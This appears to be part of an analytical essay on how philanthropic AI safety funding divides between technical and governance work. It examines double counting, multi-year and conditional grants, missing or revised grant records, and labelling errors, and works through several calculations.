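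When an organization fits two categories, giving a range is more honest than forcing a choice. In the breakdown of SFF's 2025 round by cause, each organization was assigned one or two causes. The minimum for AI counts only the clear cases ($28.2 million), and the maximum adds every mixed case in full ($30.6 million). For SFF's 20 largest grants in each year, the same method gives wide but non-overlapping ranges for the governance share, 12–31% in 2023 and 70–83% in 2025.

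### Field-building

FAR.AI also has a two-year, $6.65 million grant for events and outreach. It is meant to build the fields of both AI safety research and governance, according to Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Field Building (2025)*. This grant is easy to leave out of the governance share because it has its own entry. But the field-building inside FAR.AI's $28.7 million grant has no entry of its own, so two workshops run by the same staff could be counted in different categories.

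Some authors don't leave field-building out at all. Coefficient Giving's governance team gave at least $140 million in 2025, which is 47% of what the technical and governance teams gave together. Its two public lists for AI and catastrophic risks total $409 million, so governance was about 34% of the wider amount:

140 / 409 ≈ 34%

Both figures are legitimate, but they measure different things. The difference between one author's 47% and another's 34% therefore doesn't show that governance's share has fallen.

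### Multi-year grants

Coefficient Giving announced $68 million for Epoch AI over three years, while Epoch lists $22,732,096 from Coefficient Giving in October 2026. That is about a third of $68 million, so Epoch is almost certainly listing one year of the same grant.

A database that used both records and matched them by amount would count them as two grants totaling $90.7 million. Trace, Manifund's grant database, uses both kinds of record, so it runs this risk.

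Some commitments are also conditional. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base of $108 million and another $52 million that depends on hiring success and computing needs. Counting the full $160 million as 2026 funding assumes that the conditional third will arrive that year, but it may arrive years later or not at all.

The delay between approval and payment matters less. In 2024 the median wait after formal approval was 22 days for US nonprofits and 76 days for universities outside the US, according to Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process*. That can push a grant approved in December into the next year, but it has little effect on grants approved in spring.

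### Regranted money

The UK's Alignment Project shows how double counting happens. UK AISI says the project's total of £27 million (about $34 million) includes money from partners. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announces a $7.5 million gift to the same fund, so adding the two figures counts that gift twice.

Counting the $7.5 million gift a second time would have little effect on the governance share, because the gift is small compared with the whole field. It would lower governance from 35.0% to 34.4% in the 2025 estimate that includes public and company money.

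When two funders report the same money, an analyst has to choose whose record to delete, and careful analysts choose differently. *Historical EA funding data* (Jacco, 2025) adds up giving by funders linked to effective altruism, much of it for causes other than AI. Some of Open Philanthropy's money passed through GiveWell, a charity evaluator that also makes grants. Jacco subtracted that money from Open Philanthropy's total, while an earlier analyst named Tyler subtracted it from GiveWell's. Jacco thought Tyler had dropped every GiveWell grant that Open Philanthropy had helped fund, which removes too much because it also deletes other donors' contributions to those grants.

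When a funder gives money to a regranting fund, it usually makes sense to estimate the governance share from the fund's own grants and delete the record of the original gift. A gift from Coefficient Giving to such a fund, for example, doesn't show what kind of work the money paid for, but the fund's grants do. This works only if the fund publishes its grants.

### Missing grants

Late publication can cause much larger errors than double counting. The technical grants that Manifund found missing from Coefficient Giving's main AI list for 2026, including Resolution's, are worth about as much as everything on it. Adding them would roughly halve any governance share calculated from the list. If the listed money were split evenly, for example, the share would fall from 50% to 25%:

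120.3 / (240.6 + 240) ≈ 25%

Some governance grants may be missing too, so 25% isn't an estimate for 2026. It shows that the list can't yet support one.

Coefficient Giving's *Our Process for Publishing Grants* explains some of the gaps. Entries usually appear within a few months, but staff sometimes wait for the grantee's announcement or combine similar grants into one entry. In the Resolution case, the grant became public in July and was still missing from the list in November, so waiting for an announcement doesn't explain the gap.

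Coefficient Giving never publishes some grants. Open Philanthropy's *Our process for publishing grant pages* cites privacy, grantees' safety, and contentious political work, where publication could help opponents prepare. The last reason applies much more often to governance than to interpretability research, so even an old list of grants may understate governance work, and outsiders can't measure by how much. A recent list may also understate technical work because large grants are published late.

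Missing grants have already distorted an analysis of a wider set of causes. Jacco first concluded that grantmaking linked to effective altruism had fallen steadily since 2022. A commenter suggested that Open Philanthropy's database might lack as much as half of its 2025 spending on global catastrophic risks. Jacco then used higher figures that allowed for unpublished grants, added several other funders, and decided that the new data contradicted the earlier conclusion.

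Smaller funders have gaps as well:

- The Long-Term Future Fund's public database lists 700 grants worth $30.6 million, while its payout chart shows 823 worth $35.5 million. The database therefore lacks about 14% of the money, although the two sources agree to the dollar for 2025.
- For 2026, the same database had $0.69 million by November, less than half of the $1.52 million in the chart. Two weeks earlier it had only $0.3 million.
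- BlueDot reported 1,181 small "rapid grants" worth $3.50 million by November 1, but its browsable list had only 851 entries, worth $2.09 million.

Sites that copy these lists can add errors. A user of the *EA Grants Database* found no Coefficient Giving grants after September, though Coefficient Giving's own pages had newer ones. Another noticed that the smallest "grants" seemed to be parsing errors. The developer replied that both problems should now be fixed.

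The 47% estimate for Coefficient Giving in 2025 avoids most of these problems because it uses totals that the funder published for its teams, so entries missing from the public list don't affect it. The estimate still depends on what each team funds.

### Revised grants

Funders also change entries after publishing them. Manifund thinks changed dates or categories explain the $12 million drop in the 2025 total for Coefficient Giving's second fund. Removing that much from one side of the 2025 team totals would move the governance share by about two points, to 45% or 49% depending on the side.

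Individual grants can change much more. Open Philanthropy's *FAR AI — AI Alignment Research Projects (2024)* (2024) lists $2.4 million for several alignment projects mentored by the researcher Ethan Perez. Longterm Wiki's copy, *FAR.AI — AI Alignment Research Projects (July 2024)*, lists $680,000 and notes a change in September 2025. The purpose and mentor match, so this is almost certainly the same grant, cut by 72% for reasons neither page gives.

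SFF's 2026 round shrank too, from $64.58 million to $63.13 million in about two weeks. During that time SFF withdrew one recommendation because of the recipient's public statements. Anyone publishing a total from these lists should give the download date, because without it later readers can't tell a mistake from a revision.

### Labels assigned by AI

Manifund gives no error rate for Trace's AI-assigned cause labels, but a simple model shows what mistakes could do. Let s be the true governance share and e the fraction of money on each side that has the wrong label. The measured share is then:

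measured share = s × (1 − e) + (1 − s) × e

Labeling errors that are equally common on both sides pull the measured share toward 50%. If governance really received 20% of the money and 15% of the money on each side was mislabeled, its measured share would be 29%. A true share of 50% would still be measured as 50%. A share near half calculated from Trace would therefore need checking before it could confirm the 47%.

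Real mistakes may be lopsided. Putting Resolution's grant on the governance side would do more damage than mislabeling all of BlueDot's grants.

People, like AI, can categorize grants inconsistently. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists two grants for the International Dialogues on AI Safety, meetings of leading scientists from around the world. The foundation put the 2025 grant under "Special Initiatives" and the 2026 grant under an area with "Governance" in its name. Someone who searched only the governance area would think the support began in 2026.

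### Estimates for funders that publish little

Three of the forecasts for 2026 in Manifund's bulletin changed sharply between August and November, in millions of dollars:

| Funder | August estimate | November estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Longview Philanthropy | 350 | 200 |
| SFF | 30 | 64 |
| Lightcone Commons | 20 | 45 |

Manifund first estimated Longview's full-year figure by doubling the rise in a running total on Longview's website, from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June. It later switched to the $200 million target from Longview's hiring materials. Both methods are defensible, but the first gives a figure 75% higher than the second.

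An itemized list of grants from even one of Longview, Macroscopic and AISTOF would improve the estimate of the governance share more than better totals would. If the $105 million that the three gave in 2025 were really $95 million or $115 million, the 35–60% range in the opening table would hardly change.

### A worked example

Coefficient Giving's grants to Redwood Research, Epoch AI and FAR.AI illustrate the combined effect of these counting choices. The grants aren't a sample, so the results don't estimate how Coefficient Giving divides its money. The calculations use $70 million over two years for Redwood (the actual amount is slightly higher), $68 million over three years for Epoch, and $28.7 million over three years for FAR.AI. Redwood and FAR.AI count as technical in every calculation.

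With Epoch as governance:

68 / (70 + 68 + 28.7) = 68 / 166.7 ≈ 41%

With Epoch as technical, nothing is left on the governance side:

0 / 166.7 = 0%

Now count Epoch as governance again, but spread each grant evenly over its term. Redwood gets 70 / 2 = $35 million a year, Epoch gets 68 / 3 ≈ $22.7 million, and FAR.AI gets 28.7 / 3 ≈ $9.6 million:

22.7 / (35 + 22.7 + 9.6) = 22.7 / 67.3 ≈ 34%

Finally, go back to the full amounts and add Resolution's $160 million on the technical side:

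68 / (166.7 + 160) = 68 / 326.7 ≈ 21%

With only Resolution's guaranteed $108 million, the share is 25%. Resolution can't join the yearly calculation because its grant has no published term.

The 34% applies only while all three grants are running. If they started together, Redwood's would end after two years, and governance's share in the third year would be 70%:

22.7 / (22.7 + 9.6) = 22.7 / 32.3 ≈ 70%

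Yearly amounts can change sharply when one large grant ends. Redwood would probably get a renewal, but no current list of grants can include it.

The split also depends on which grants the example includes. Longterm Wiki's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy — General Support (2025)* records $11.5 million for a think tank that clearly does governance work. Adding this grant to the original three raises the governance share from 41% to 45%. Treating half of FAR.AI's grant as field-building, and so excluding that half, also gives 45%.

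### Which conclusions hold up?

Both technical and governance work received a substantial part of philanthropic money in 2025. To test this, take the funders in the 35–60% range and make every doubtful choice in the same direction. At the low end, a quarter of the Coefficient Giving governance team's money is really technical, and so is all of the $105 million from funders that publish no split. At the high end, that $105 million is all governance, and so is $25 million of benchmarks from the technical team:

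low: (105 + 9.3) / 423.5 ≈ 27%

high: (165 + 9.3 + 105) / 423.5 ≈ 66%

Adding the public and company money for 2025, and counting all of it as technical, lowers the bottom of the range for governance's share to 21%. Even at these unlikely extremes, both sides get more than a trivial amount.

SFF also shifted toward governance under other ways of counting, as long as the same rules apply in both years. Even with tests counted as governance, the governance share rose from 49% to 81%.

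How much governance funding has grown since 2023 depends on whether grants are counted when they are committed or spread over the years they cover. Coefficient Giving's commitments clearly rose several-fold, from $18.4 million in the series that probably describes it to over $140 million in 2025. But if the 2025 grants all run for three years, they would provide about $47 million a year, only slightly more than the $42.4 million for 2023 with CSET's grants spread out. Payments from 2024 grants would add to the 2025 figure, so governance groups very likely had more to spend in 2025, though perhaps not several times more.

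Some other conclusions depend on the method:

- Technical work probably received slightly more than governance from Coefficient Giving in 2025, but moving benchmarks to governance reverses the order.
- The 46-fold rise in governance money from 2018 to 2023 in *A genealogy of AI safety*, the 2026 history of the field, depends on a tiny starting figure and on leaving out CSET.
- A change of five points from one year to the next is too small to mean anything, unless the same person classified both years from equally complete lists.

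### What better data would need

A shared set of categories would make the largest difference. It would need written rules for classifying tests, forecasting, security and technical governance, and a "mixed" label for grants that support several kinds of work. Grantees that know how they will spend a mixed grant could give rough percentages. Without those percentages, the split would be a range, as in the breakdown of SFF's 2025 round.

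Each entry should also give the amount for each year and mark any conditional part. Packard already publishes the length of its grants, which is enough for a rough estimate of the yearly amounts. Coefficient Giving often gave the length in a short summary on its older grant pages, but it stopped writing summaries for most grants in mid-2025, shortly before its grants became much larger.

Finally, two people should classify the same grants without seeing each other's answers. Suppose they agree that 42% of the money is governance and 48% is technical, but disagree about the other 10%. The governance share is then between 42% and 52%, and readers can look up the disputed grants and decide for themselves. The disagreements would also show where the rules are unclear, though both people could still make the same mistake on grants they agree about.

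This wouldn't take long for the largest funder. Coefficient Giving's two lists have 232 grants for 2025, so one person spending ten minutes on each would need about 39 hours. Trace's more than 4,900 grants would take over 800 hours at the same rate, so it would make sense to start with the largest grants.

No current project is known to do all three. Trace comes closest to providing the raw material. *Announcing Trace* invites corrections, and the AI safety funding recorded in the database grew from $2.8 billion in August 2026 to $3.5 billion by November. Anyone could add the missing labels and yearly amounts to a copy, because Manifund has placed no copyright restrictions on the compilation.
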